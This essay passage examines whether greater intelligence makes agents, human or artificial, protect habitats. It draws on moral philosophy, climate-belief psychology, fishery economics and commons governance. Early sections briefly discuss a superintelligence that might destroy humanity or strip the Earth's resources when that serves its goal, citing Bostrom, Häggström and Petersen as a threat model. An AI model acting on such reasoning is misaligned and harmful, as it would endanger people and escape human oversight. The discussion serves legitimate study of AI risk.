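Häggström points out that even if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover them, and discovering them would have to make it act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent did the same for internalism, which connects moral judgement with motivation. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41).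 Dung thinks that people who believe in moral truths are less likely to be internalists, so the real share is probably lower.

Dung also argues that internalism would not make an intelligent agent behave well. A professor of ethics might always know what to say about right and wrong but feel no motivation to act on it. A strict internalist would say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements, because these always motivate people. But this only concerns what counts as a moral judgement, and the professor behaves the same either way. A superintelligence might likewise write excellent papers on ethics and still destroy the world, whether or not its conclusions count as moral judgements.

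An agent that did act on the moral truth might still be bad for habitats. Häggström considers the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that accepted this would have reason to turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. It would have no reason to keep forests, lakes or human beings if they produced less.

Häggström, with help from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, also describes a position between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. On this view, agents' goals might change as they reflect until they reach one of several stable end points, and an agent's starting goals would determine which one it reached. For example, a manager who began with some affection for wildlife might end up protecting a lake, while an equally intelligent manager who began by counting fish might end up farming it.

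### Learning what a goal means

Steve Petersen argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that intelligence could lead to ethics without any special moral truths. He begins by pointing out that even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible is vague. For example, it does not specify whether staples count, or clips that nobody is left to use. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so a machine with this goal would have to learn what its goal is. Keeping a lake healthy is at least as vague a goal, since someone might consider a lake full of farmed carp healthy.

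Petersen argues that an agent can learn a final goal by looking for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. He is answering the objection that an agent seems to need a standard for judging a new final goal. According to the objection, if the agent has such a standard, that was its real final goal all along, and if it has none, any change is arbitrary. He interprets Scrooge this way, Charles Dickens's miser who comes to value warmth and cheer more than money. It is hard to say whether Scrooge has acquired a new final goal or has learned what makes him happy.

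Coherence also requires an agent to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen uses the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, does not mind the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks that someone who has to work against her future self in this way is not reasoning well even about how to reach her goals.

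Software can copy itself, which makes it hard to distinguish a program's future self from a separate descendant that inherits its goals. Looking back, the program would also find no sharp line between its goals and its designers' goals, or between its designers' goals and other people's. Petersen concludes that the program would try to reconcile all of these goals, and that this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

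Petersen acknowledges that coherence alone does not make an agent ethical, since a cruel emperor could consistently try to cause as much suffering as possible. He also thinks his argument may not apply to an agent with a simple goal that needs no learning. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical at about 30 per cent. In a later paper, *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), he says that one of the problems facing this approach is how a system could learn its final values.

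The inference from "no sharp line" to equal concern is also doubtful. Noon is very different from midnight, even though no sharp line separates day from night. Similarly, a machine might give its designers' goals great weight and everyone else's very little. Even if it did reconcile everyone's goals, those goals would include people's desire for cheap fish as well as their love of lakes.

### The argument from self-interest

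An agent that does not value a habitat for its own sake may still protect it out of need. Bostrom argues that most agents with goals about the future have a reason to stay in existence, because they can then help to achieve those goals. An agent that would die without a lake therefore has a reason to preserve it, whatever else the agent wants. A more intelligent agent should recognise this more easily.

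The argument works well for an owner who controls the whole lake, depends on its fish and expects to live there for a very long time. If the lake holds 50 tonnes of fish, the owner can take 10 tonnes a year indefinitely and would be foolish to take more.

Other agents can create a similar reason by making threats. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees because that results in more paperclips. A government that fines polluters gives them a reason to protect a river they do not care about, although they may pollute again once they expect to escape the fine.

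An agent has less reason to protect a lake if it can leave. A company that empties a lake in one year catches 60 tonnes of fish. If it can fish only one lake at a time but can lease a fresh one every year, moving on brings in six times as much as staying. Self-interest then gives the company a reason to protect a lake only when it is running out of new ones.

An agent may also replace what the habitat provides. Suppose the owner could drain the lake and grow crops worth 12 tonnes of fish a year. Since the lake can yield at most 10 tonnes, the owner would gain by draining it. Skill can strengthen this incentive, because a better farmer gets more from the drained land. Intelligence may therefore help agents understand how much they depend on a habitat and also help them reduce that dependence.

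Self-interest also does not protect a habitat from damage that appears after the agent's death. An 80-year-old owner who cares only about himself needs the lake to last only for the rest of his life. If he preserves it for his grandchildren, he does so because he cares about them. Companies can outlive people, but the manager who decides how many fish to catch may plan to leave in three years. Even agents who expect to be there when the damage comes may be too impatient to prevent it.

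Humanity as a whole has a strong reason to look after the Earth, since it currently has nowhere else to live. But humanity does not decide as a single agent, and the people who make the decisions can often move somewhere safer, buy food from elsewhere or expect to die before the worst damage occurs.

An AI system might depend even less on living things, because it needs electricity and computer hardware rather than food. Bostrom warns against relying on an AI's need to cooperate with people. If the AI came to expect that destroying humanity would serve its goal better, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". He also argues that a superintelligence could find uses for far more than one planet's resources. Even one that cared only about its home planet might harvest resources elsewhere to build computers and defences for that planet.

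A cautious agent might keep species it does not need yet in case they prove useful later. For instance, a wild trout might carry resistance to a disease that kills farmed fish. This caution makes more sense the less the agent understands about a lake. But an agent that understood the trout well enough might keep only a few frozen tissue samples.

A self-interested agent has reason to protect only the parts of a habitat that it uses or may use. The owner who takes 10 tonnes a year indefinitely keeps the lake at half the stock it would hold without fishing. If a foreign carp would yield 12 tonnes a year, the owner has a reason to introduce it, even if it wipes out the native trout. Reeds, frogs and herons would survive only if they helped the carp or were not worth removing.

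## Foreseeing slow damage and believing it

An agent that wants to keep a habitat, whether for its own sake or out of need, still has to notice when the habitat is in danger. Intelligence should help with this more than with caring or patience, since Gottfredson's definition includes planning and learning from experience. But people may fail to work out what will happen, or may disbelieve an accurate forecast. The evidence that intelligence helps is stronger for making forecasts than for believing accurate ones.

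### The bathtub problem

Slow damage usually involves a stock, an amount that builds up or runs down over time, like the water in a bath. The flows are the stock's rates of gain and loss. The water rises whenever the tap adds more than the drain removes, even if someone is turning the tap down.

Suppose a bath can hold 100 litres and contains 80. The tap adds 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 5. Someone starts turning the tap down, so that it adds 10 litres in the first minute, then 9, 8, 7 and 6, and a steady 5 after that. The bath gains 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 litres, or 15 in all, and the water settles at 95 litres. The water keeps rising throughout those five minutes even though the tap is slowing. If the person waits two minutes before starting, the bath already holds 90 litres. It then has room for only 10 of the 15 litres it would gain while the tap slows, so it overflows in the third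 minute of turning the tap down.

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air in much the same way. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) noted that people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. The concentration would therefore keep rising, even as emissions fell, until emissions equalled removal. They tested whether 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology understood this. Most believed that the concentration could stabilise while emissions stayed above removal, which is like believing that a bath will never overflow if it fills faster than it drains.

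People often assume that a system's output will look like its input, so they expect carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to fall when emissions fall. This mistake doesn't come from ignorance of chemistry. The same assumption suggests that a government can reduce its debt by halving its yearly deficit, but the debt keeps growing as long as there is any deficit.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney think this mistake encourages people to "wait and see", since someone who expects the climate to respond quickly to lower emissions can reasonably put off cutting them until the harm is obvious. They suggest that low public support for cutting emissions may be due more to such misconceptions than to high discount rates or uncertainty about the danger. If so, some people who seem impatient have instead misjudged how the climate will respond. The experiments are better evidence that people make this mistake than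 that it lowers their support for cutting emissions, because a person may understand how greenhouse gases accumulate and still oppose cuts because of their cost.

MIT admits few people who do badly on tests, so the result is strong evidence that high ability alone doesn't prevent the mistake. Finding out whether less able people make it more often would require testing a wider range of people.

### Managing a stock alone

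The Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes tested whether people would still overfish when no rival could benefit from their restraint. In the experiment, described in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock as its sole owner. Nobody had fished the stocks before.

They still bought too many boats. On average, they ended up with 60 per cent more fishing capacity than they needed and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. Moxnes thought they had probably misperceived feedback, meaning they misjudged how their catches would change the stock and therefore later catches.

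The lake from the opening section shows how easily this can happen. Before anyone fishes it, the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish. An owner can land 15 tonnes a year for six years before the stock falls to about 51 tonnes, and each catch makes it seem that the lake can support a fleet that lands that much. But the lake can sustain a catch of at most 10 tonnes a year, and the early catches came mostly from fish that had accumulated before the owner arrived. An owner who buys enough boats to land 15 tonnes a year therefore has half as many again as the lake can support, and those boats last for years.

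An earlier experiment started instead with a resource already in poor condition. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes (1996) asked people to set reindeer quotas for a district where overgrazing had badly depleted the lichen that the animals eat. Every participant over-exploited the lichen. Moxnes attributed this largely to static thinking, which ignores how a stock changes over time. The lichen keeps shrinking for as long as the herd eats more than grows back, so a small cut in the herd may only slow the decline. A static thinker might expect the same cut to bring slightly more lichen.

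These experiments weaken the idea that giving someone secure ownership of a habitat is enough to protect it. Even an owner who wants to preserve a fish stock can deplete it by mistake. Most participants in the fishing experiment came from the industry, so they had relevant experience.

### Intelligence and complex systems

More intelligent people might still do better at such tasks. Psychologists study this with "complex problem solving" tests, in which participants have to work out how a simulated system of interacting parts behaves and then steer it towards a target.

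*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and success in controlling the systems was 0.43, so intelligence accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in success. If both measures follow bell curves, about 64 per cent of people in the upper half for intelligence would also be in the upper half for control. The correlation is about twice the one between mental ability and job performance in this century's studies.

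The strength of the link depended on how researchers measured control, but not on how they measured intelligence. The most recent approach, which gives people several small systems instead of one large one, produced the strongest correlations. One reason may be that small systems can be scored more reliably. But a system with only a few variables also resembles an ordinary reasoning test more than a fishery does, so the correlations may be stronger partly because the two tests are similar.

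The evidence from MIT and Norway is compatible with this correlation, because a correlation measures how people perform relative to one another. Suppose ten managers run identical lakes and the most intelligent one has the most fish left. The correlation could be high even if all ten overfished, and the most intelligent manager might still lose the remaining fish eventually.

Simulations also respond far faster than habitats do. Someone who makes a bad decision in a laboratory can often see the result within minutes and try again. A fishery manager may wait years to see the effect of one quota, and by then the weather and the price of fish will have changed too. The delay and these other changes make it harder to learn from experience, so intelligence may help less in a real fishery than the tests suggest.

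### Ability and concern about climate change

Most people don't forecast the climate themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe scientists. We would naturally expect people who understand science better to be more worried.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this expectation in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. They asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme). The participants also answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. One problem was to find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more. Many people quickly answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

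People who scored higher on scientific knowledge (correlation with concern −0.05) or numeracy (−0.09) were slightly less concerned, though each measure accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in concern. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people are unconcerned mainly because they can't follow the evidence, but they don't show that understanding science makes people complacent.

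People's values made a much larger difference. Kahan and colleagues compared "hierarchical individualists", who favour clear social ranks and dislike interference with commerce, with "egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective action. The first group rated the risk at 3.15 on average and the second at 7.4. Concern rose slightly with scientific knowledge and numeracy among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) but fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the highest scorers. Their disagreement about the risks of nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

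Kahan and colleagues proposed that people use their reasoning ability to protect their place in a group. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can lose that person friends. A worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change might be shunned, and so might an English professor in Boston who calls the science a hoax. So each person benefits from believing what their friends believe, and a clever person is better at finding evidence for the group's position and explaining away evidence against it. This helps each person socially, but if everybody does it, the public is slow to accept a danger that threatens them all.

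On this account, more intelligence could make public disagreement worse, because the Boston professor and the refinery worker would both become better at defending what they already believed. But Kahan and colleagues called the explanation provisional and asked for experiments to test it. The survey showed a wider gap among people with better scores, but that gap could have other causes. For example, such people may read more news and get it from sources that already disagree with each other.

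Welsch (2022), in *What shapes cognitions of climate change in Europe?*, found a similar pattern in about 30,000 survey responses from 23 European countries. People with university degrees were more likely to believe that humans are changing the climate and that the effects are bad, but political differences were also wider among them. On an 11-point scale of how bad the effects will be, the expected difference between someone on the far left and someone on the far right was about 0.9 points for people without a degree and 1.2 for people with one. Education is only a rough stand-in for ability, and this study was also a survey.

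### Testing the explanation

An experiment can test the explanation by giving everyone the same evidence and changing only whether its conclusion suits them. Kahan's group later did this with tables of results from made-up studies. An invented table about lakes shows why such tables are difficult to read:

| | Fish recovered | Fish declined |
|---|---|---|
| Lakes with a catch limit | 200 | 100 |
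| Lakes without a limit | 80 | 20 |

The fish recovered in only 67 per cent of the lakes with a limit, compared with 80 per cent of those without one. The limit may still seem to have worked because the number 200 stands out, but a numerate person is more likely to work out the percentages.

Kahan's group found that numeracy helped people read a table about gun control correctly only when the right answer suited their politics. This looked like direct evidence that able people stop using their skill when they dislike the answer it gives.

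In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans. Defenders of the original result had said failed replications used unrepresentative samples, so the team confirmed with one of the original researchers that its panel was good enough. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

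People showed political bias, as they were about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped almost exactly as much when the right answer didn't suit their politics as when it did. For gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the result was slightly opposite to the prediction, but this could easily have been due to chance.

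Stagnaro and colleagues also listed earlier replication attempts, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. The successful attempt was an Australian study of climate change, a topic that Stagnaro's team did not include, so their experiment alone does not rule out the effect for climate.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) reports more recent evidence for the same conclusion, from two studies with a total of 1,754 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read two invented sets of results, one in which stricter rules reduced carbon dioxide emissions and another in which they increased them. People tended to interpret the results to fit their existing views of such rules, and numerate people did so about as much as others. But numerate people were more likely to notice that the two sets of results disagreed.

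The wider disagreement among able people in Kahan's survey may therefore be real, but the favoured explanation, that they are more biased towards conclusions they like, looks doubtful. They seem to have this bias to about the same degree as other people, which agrees with Stanovich's finding that "myside bias" is nearly unrelated to intelligence.

### The effect of thinking longer

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tested how deliberation affects people's views. They asked Americans how far they agreed with six arguments, three supporting the scientific consensus on climate change and three opposing it. To keep some participants from deliberating, they gave them 28 seconds for each argument and a pattern of dots to remember at the same time. The others could think for as long as they liked. The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random,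 so a difference between the groups would show an effect of thinking rather than of being the kind of person who thinks a lot.

Bago and colleagues found that more thought brought people's judgements closer to what they already believed about climate change. Those who accepted climate change became less persuaded by arguments against it, while those who denied it became more persuaded. If people think in order to defend their party, more thought should move Republicans and Democrats further apart, but the researchers found no such effect once they accounted for existing beliefs. Party and belief are related, but most Republicans in the study accepted that humans cause climate change.

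Thinking longer did not clearly change how people judged the arguments for the consensus. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had already heard these arguments and made up their minds. In a further study of 4,733 people, thinking longer had the most effect on judgements of unfamiliar arguments, which supported this explanation.

People can reasonably judge new evidence by what they already believe. Suppose two villagers hear a report that the fish in their lake are increasing, and both assume that such reports are right 70 per cent of the time. Anna was 95 per cent sure that the fish were declining, and by the rules of probability she should now be 89 per cent sure. Ben was 95 per cent sure that they were increasing, and he should now be 98 per cent sure. Both have reasoned correctly from the same report, but they still disagree. If Ben is wrong about the lake, his mistake comes from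 what he believed before the report, and being better at probability would not have prevented it.

The results could also mean that people make excuses for beliefs they would be embarrassed to give up. Bago and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot fully distinguish this from honest reasoning, but they prefer honest reasoning as the explanation because it is simpler. Party loyalty may already have shaped people's beliefs, for example through the news they watch. If so, adjusting for those beliefs would hide part of the influence of party loyalty.

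Whether more information would help depends on which explanation is right. If able people reason to protect their group, it may only give them better excuses, but if they reason honestly from false beliefs, accurate information from sources they trust could help over time. Neither explanation supports simply telling people to think harder, since deliberation moved people who denied climate change further from the scientific consensus.

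### From belief to action

Numeracy tests and university degrees are imperfect substitutes for an intelligence test. *Associations Between Big-5 Personality Traits, Cognitive Ability, and Climate Beliefs and Behaviours* (Freminot, Major-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used IQ scores from people born in and around the English city of Bristol in the early 1990s. The participants took a test of vocabulary and abstract patterns at about 15 and answered questions about climate change at about 30. Because the IQ test came first, their views on climate change are unlikely to have affected their scores.

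People with higher IQs were more concerned about climate change, unlike the more numerate Americans in Kahan's survey. They were also more certain that it was happening and more inclined to blame humans for it. A person with 15 more IQ points had about 2.4 times the odds of giving a more certain answer about whether the climate is changing. Nearly everybody accepted that it might be changing, so the difference was mostly between "probably" and "definitely".

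Several things could explain the contrast with the American survey. The people in Bristol were young, they answered a decade later, and climate change is more politically divisive in the United States than in many other countries. A link between ability and belief may depend on what the surrounding society believes, so it would be a mistake to generalize from either result.

The Bristol participants also reported which of 17 actions they had taken because of climate change, such as recycling more, flying less or installing solar panels. They averaged about five. Each extra IQ point was associated with 0.06 more actions, or 0.9 more for 15 points. IQ accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation, more than any of the five personality traits in the study. Openness to new experiences came second at 2.5 per cent.

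Freminot and colleagues allowed for sex, ethnicity and several facts about the participants' mothers, including education and home ownership. They had no early measure of the participants' politics or schooling, either of which might influence both IQ and views on climate change. IQ may also influence those views through education, since people who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer and may learn about the climate there. Only about 2,100 of the more than 14,000 people in the original group had enough data for the analysis of actions, and those with complete data were more likely to be women and less likely to come from deprived areas.

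The participants reported their own behaviour, so some may have exaggerated. Freminot and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain all their results, partly because IQ was not associated with the most virtuous-sounding answer to every question. But even honest answers are a poor guide to how much carbon dioxide an action saves. Recycling more and flying less count equally in the total, although frequent flyers can save far more by giving up flights. People who have never been able to afford a flight get no credit for reducing air travel. More than 60 per cent of the participants said they had cut waste, recycled more or used less plastic, while fewer than 20 per cent said they had flown less.

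### Income and environmental footprint

The number of green actions people take is a poor measure of their effect on a habitat. In *Good Intents, but Low Impacts*, Stephanie Moser and Silke Kleinhückelkotten (2018) found that people in a sample of the German population who saw themselves as environmentally minded reported more green behaviour, but income was the best predictor of total energy use and carbon footprint. Richer people can afford larger homes and more travel, and environmentally minded people often concentrate on actions that save little.

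This matters for intelligence because people with higher IQs tend to earn more, as Strenze found. Intelligence could therefore reduce a person's footprint through concern and increase it through income. Suppose, using invented figures, that 15 extra IQ points lead somebody to save 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year through greener habits, but also to earn enough to pay for an extra holiday flight that emits one tonne. This person would appear to do more for the climate on the Bristol questionnaire while emitting more overall. The true balance could go either way, and to find it researchers would need to measure intelligence, income and footprint in the same people.

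Even a complete measure of a person's environmental footprint would leave out much of what they do at work and in politics. For example, an engineer who flies to conferences may design a cheaper solar panel, and someone who consumes little may vote against every limit on fishing.

Sternberg argues that g is a poor guide to how well people adapt, which suggests that g should also be a poor predictor of their views about climate change. The evidence mostly supports this. In the American survey, numeracy and scientific knowledge barely predicted concern, while values predicted it strongly. In Bristol, IQ predicted concern and action, but too weakly to be much use in guessing what any one person thought or did.

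However, the Bristol result is not especially weak by the standards of intelligence research. In studies from this century, mental ability accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in job performance, and few psychologists would call it irrelevant to work. It would be inconsistent to accept those studies as evidence that g matters at work but dismiss the 4 per cent for climate actions. Sternberg is right that g leaves most differences in climate views unexplained, but people in Bristol with higher g tended to hold views closer to the science.

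The Bristol questionnaire also asked whether "what you do, however small," will make a difference to the climate in the long term. About half of the participants said yes, a fifth said no and the rest were unsure. People with higher IQs were more likely to say no and less likely to be unsure, but no less likely to say yes. Freminot and colleagues suggest that the higher scorers who said no may have been right, since one person's actions are unlikely to have a meaningful effect on the climate.

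Higher scorers nevertheless took more action on average, perhaps out of principle or habit, or because they hoped to influence others. In the fishing village, too, one household cannot save the lake by stopping overfishing on its own, and a clever household may see this sooner than its neighbours.

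## When a skilled user exhausts a resource

A fishery can collapse even when everyone forecasts its future correctly. An owner who knows exactly how fast the fish breed may still prefer to sell them all now. When several people fish the same stock, each may lose by being the only one to hold back. Intelligence could help people avoid both outcomes, but it also helps them see when taking more fish would be profitable.

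### An owner who sells the last fish

In *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973), the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark showed that an owner who wants to make as much money as possible from a fish stock may do best by wiping it out. He was disputing a 1962 study of Pacific halibut, in which the economists James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a sole owner, however impatient, would never push a stock below the level that gives the largest lasting catch.

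Clark treated fish in the water as an investment. Fish left there produce more fish, but the owner could instead sell them and earn interest on the money. The owner should leave a tonne in the water only as long as it grows faster than the money from selling it would.

Suppose that a stock of x tonnes grows each year by

r × x × (1 − x/K) tonnes.

K is the size of the stock when nobody fishes it, and r is its yearly growth rate when it is small and has plenty of food. For the lake in the opening section, K is 100 tonnes and r is 40 per cent. In the simplest version of Clark's model, the price of fish never changes and catching them costs nothing. An extra tonne left in the water then adds r × (1 − 2x/K) tonnes to the yearly growth. The owner does best when this equals the discount rate, d, which for a business is the return it could earn on other investments. Solving for x gives the best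 stock to keep:

x = (K/2) × (1 − d/r)

If d is higher than r, the answer is negative, which means that the owner should keep no fish at all.

A slow-growing stock with a carrying capacity (K) of 100,000 tonnes and a maximum growth rate (r) of 10 per cent a year gives its largest sustainable catch, 2,500 tonnes a year, when it is kept at 50,000 tonnes. An owner with a discount rate of 4 per cent does best financially by keeping only 30,000 tonnes (50,000 × 0.6), which yield 2,100 tonnes a year. At a discount rate of 12 per cent, the owner does best by selling the whole stock, because it never grows faster than 10 per cent a year.

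The table compares three plans for an owner who starts with 100,000 tonnes of fish. In each plan, the owner sells the surplus at once and then catches the yearly growth for ever. The values are in tonnes of fish sold today, and a yearly catch that continues for ever is worth one year's catch divided by the discount rate.

| Fish kept | Value at 4 per cent | Value at 12 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tonnes | 112,500 | 70,800 |
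| 30,000 tonnes | 122,500 | 87,500 |
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The owner who sells all the fish when the discount rate is 12 per cent has not misjudged them, as the participants in Moxnes's experiments did. Fish that breed faster are safer from this kind of owner. In the lake, the best stock at 12 per cent is 35 tonnes, and emptying the lake would be justified only at a rate of 40 per cent or more.

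An owner's ability can increase the danger of exhausting a resource. A business that finds investments paying 12 per cent has more reason to sell its fish and invest the money than rivals that find only 4 per cent.

Clark applied his model to blue whales, whose numbers grow more slowly than money invested elsewhere. Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, point out that his conclusion also assumed that the value of whales would not rise fast enough to make up for this. In his analysis, the species escaped extinction only because whales became more expensive to find as their numbers fell.

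### Costs, prices and small stocks

Fishing costs can greatly change the result. Suppose that catching a tonne costs a fifth of its price when there are 100,000 tonnes in the water, and that the cost doubles each time the stock halves. Fishing then stops being profitable at 20,000 tonnes. An extra tonne left in the water makes later catches cheaper as well as adding to growth, so the best stock rises from 30,000 to about 48,000 tonnes at a discount rate of 4 per cent, and from zero to about 35,000 tonnes at 12 per cent.

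Better equipment weakens this protection. If sonar halves the cost of fishing, the best stock at 12 per cent falls from 35,000 to about 22,000 tonnes. Some fish, such as herring, swim in dense shoals, so the last few shoals may be almost as cheap to catch as the first. For these species, the simple model that ignores costs may be more accurate.

Economists disagree about how often extinction would pay. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, found that special assumptions about how people catch fish lay behind a well-known article's suggestion that wiping out a slow-growing species could be best for society. Under an older assumption by H. Scott Gordon, a founder of modern fishery economics, even a very slow-growing species should survive.

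Quentin Grafton and colleagues later claimed, in *Economics of Overexploitation Revisited* (2007), that in real fisheries the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch, even at high discount rates. Clark replied that, by their own estimates for one fishery, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates would still make extinction profitable. They disagree about how catches depend on fishing effort and stock size, a relationship that owners and regulators can measure.

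A rising price gives a sole owner a reason to wait. Perrings and Kinzig draw on a 1931 theory by the American economist Harold Hotelling, in which an owner subtracts the expected yearly rise in price from the discount rate. In the example without costs, an owner with a discount rate of 12 per cent who expects prices to rise 5 per cent a year should use a rate of 7 per cent, and so keep 15,000 tonnes instead of none.

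Clark's simplest model also assumes that the owner can sell any amount at the same price. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, assumed instead that each extra tonne in a year's catch brings in less than the one before. Whether the stock survives then also depends on its initial size. A large stock may survive even if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate. Even a patient owner may endanger a small one.

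The danger to small stocks arises when a species has a minimum viable population, below which deaths exceed births. If this minimum is 10,000 tonnes and 10,100 remain, the 100 tonnes above it, growing by at most 10 per cent a year, need at least 48 years to become 10,000. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, income 48 years away is worth only about 15 per cent as much as the same income today, so an owner may do better to sell the whole stock now. Cropper notes that this requires fishing to remain profitable below the minimum, and that earlier overfishing by many users may be the reason the stock is so small.

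A government that owned the stock could use a lower discount rate than a private owner and count what people would pay simply to know that the species exists. A company has little reason to count this because it cannot charge people for that knowledge.

### Intelligence and patience

If more intelligent people have lower discount rates, they should keep larger stocks. Psychologists measure patience by offering people choices such as $20 now or $30 in a month. *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies of how such choices relate to intelligence. People with higher intelligence scores were more willing to wait, with an average correlation of 0.23, and there was no sign that researchers had left weak results unpublished. The link is about as strong as the one between mental ability and job performance in studies from this century.

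Later and larger studies also find that more intelligent people tend to be more patient. Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, report correlations from 0.17 to 0.31 and conclude that intelligence predicts patience better than personality does. The true link may be somewhat stronger, since people answer patience tests inconsistently. When people retake such a test within a year, their two results correlate at only 0.5 to 0.8.

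Income and education seem to explain part of the link between intelligence and patience. Among 1,206 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-mapping study, general intelligence correlated with patience at 0.21 when the hypothetical reward was $200 and at 0.25 when it was $40,000. Several of the individual mental tests also predicted patience, with an average correlation of 0.18, which fell to 0.12 after adjusting for income and education. Poverty can make people impatient, as Diamond's reef fishermen show, and impatience can also keep people poor.

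Keidel and colleagues suggest that people need working memory to keep a future reward in mind while ignoring the one in front of them. They also cite a study of 99 people by Basile and Toplak, in which self-control and a habit of thinking about the future fully accounted for the link between intelligence and patience. If so, intelligence would affect patience indirectly, and training or a simple reminder of future consequences might make people more patient without making them more intelligent.

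The link is weak evidence about fisheries. Someone who takes $20 now turns down a 50 per cent return in a month, whereas the owner in Clark's model may have to choose between returns of 4 and 12 per cent a year. A company's discount rate also depends little on how patient its manager is, because shareholders who could earn 12 per cent a year elsewhere may replace a manager who keeps a fish stock that grows by 4 per cent.

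### Why each user takes too much

Patient people can still ruin a stock they share. The American ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the classic explanation in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow gets all the money from it, while the damage from the extra grazing falls on every herd. Each herdsman therefore gains by adding another cow, and together they destroy the pasture.

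A game used by Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*, shows the reasoning in numbers. Each of four players takes between 0 and 10 tokens from a shared pool and earns 3 units for each token. Everyone then loses an amount that depends on the group's total, Y, so that a player who takes y tokens earns

3y − 0.01875 × Y² units.

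A single player's earnings are as follows:

| | The other three take 5 each | The other three take 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| The player takes 5 | 7.5 | −8.0 |
| The player takes 10 | 18.3 | 0 |

Taking 10 is the player's best reply to anything the others do. Four players who all reason this way earn nothing, although they would have earned 7.5 each if they had all taken 5. A player who took 5 out of habit, without working out the best reply, would leave the group better off.

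Hardin's argument also explains why crews in a fishery open to everyone act like an impatient owner. A crew that leaves a fish in the sea cannot expect to catch it later, because another crew probably will. In 1954 Gordon described how boats keep joining such a fishery until their earnings just cover their costs. In the earlier example with costs, this happens at 20,000 tonnes, which is also where an owner who cared nothing about the future would stop.

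Open access to a fishery does not always lead to extinction. According to *Open Access and Extinction* (Berck, 1979), the outcome depends on whether fishing is still profitable when the stock is below its minimum viable population. If the species in the example needs 10,000 tonnes to survive, boats stop fishing before the stock falls that low, but if it needs 30,000 tonnes, they stop too late to prevent extinction.

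A rising price gives a sole owner a reason to leave fish in the water, but it has the opposite effect on competing boats. If the price doubles, fishing remains profitable until the stock falls to 10,000 tonnes, so the boats keep fishing for longer. None of them can profit by waiting for a better price, because another boat would catch the fish first.

### Rules that communities make

Clark's result is a warning about private ownership, and a government can be impatient too. Communities can also manage a shared resource themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had done this with pastures, forests, irrigation canals and fisheries, some of them for centuries. People once thought that only strong state control or private ownership could save a shared resource, according to *The importance of cognitive diversity for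 sustaining the commons* (Baggio, Freeman and colleagues, 2019).

One of her examples was Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. This tied each family's use of the pasture to the hay it could grow, so nobody could buy cows in spring just to graze them for free. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for offenders.

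According to Baggio and colleagues, such communities often match their rules to local conditions, relate what members take to what they contribute, monitor the resource, define clearly who may use it and punish people who break the rules.

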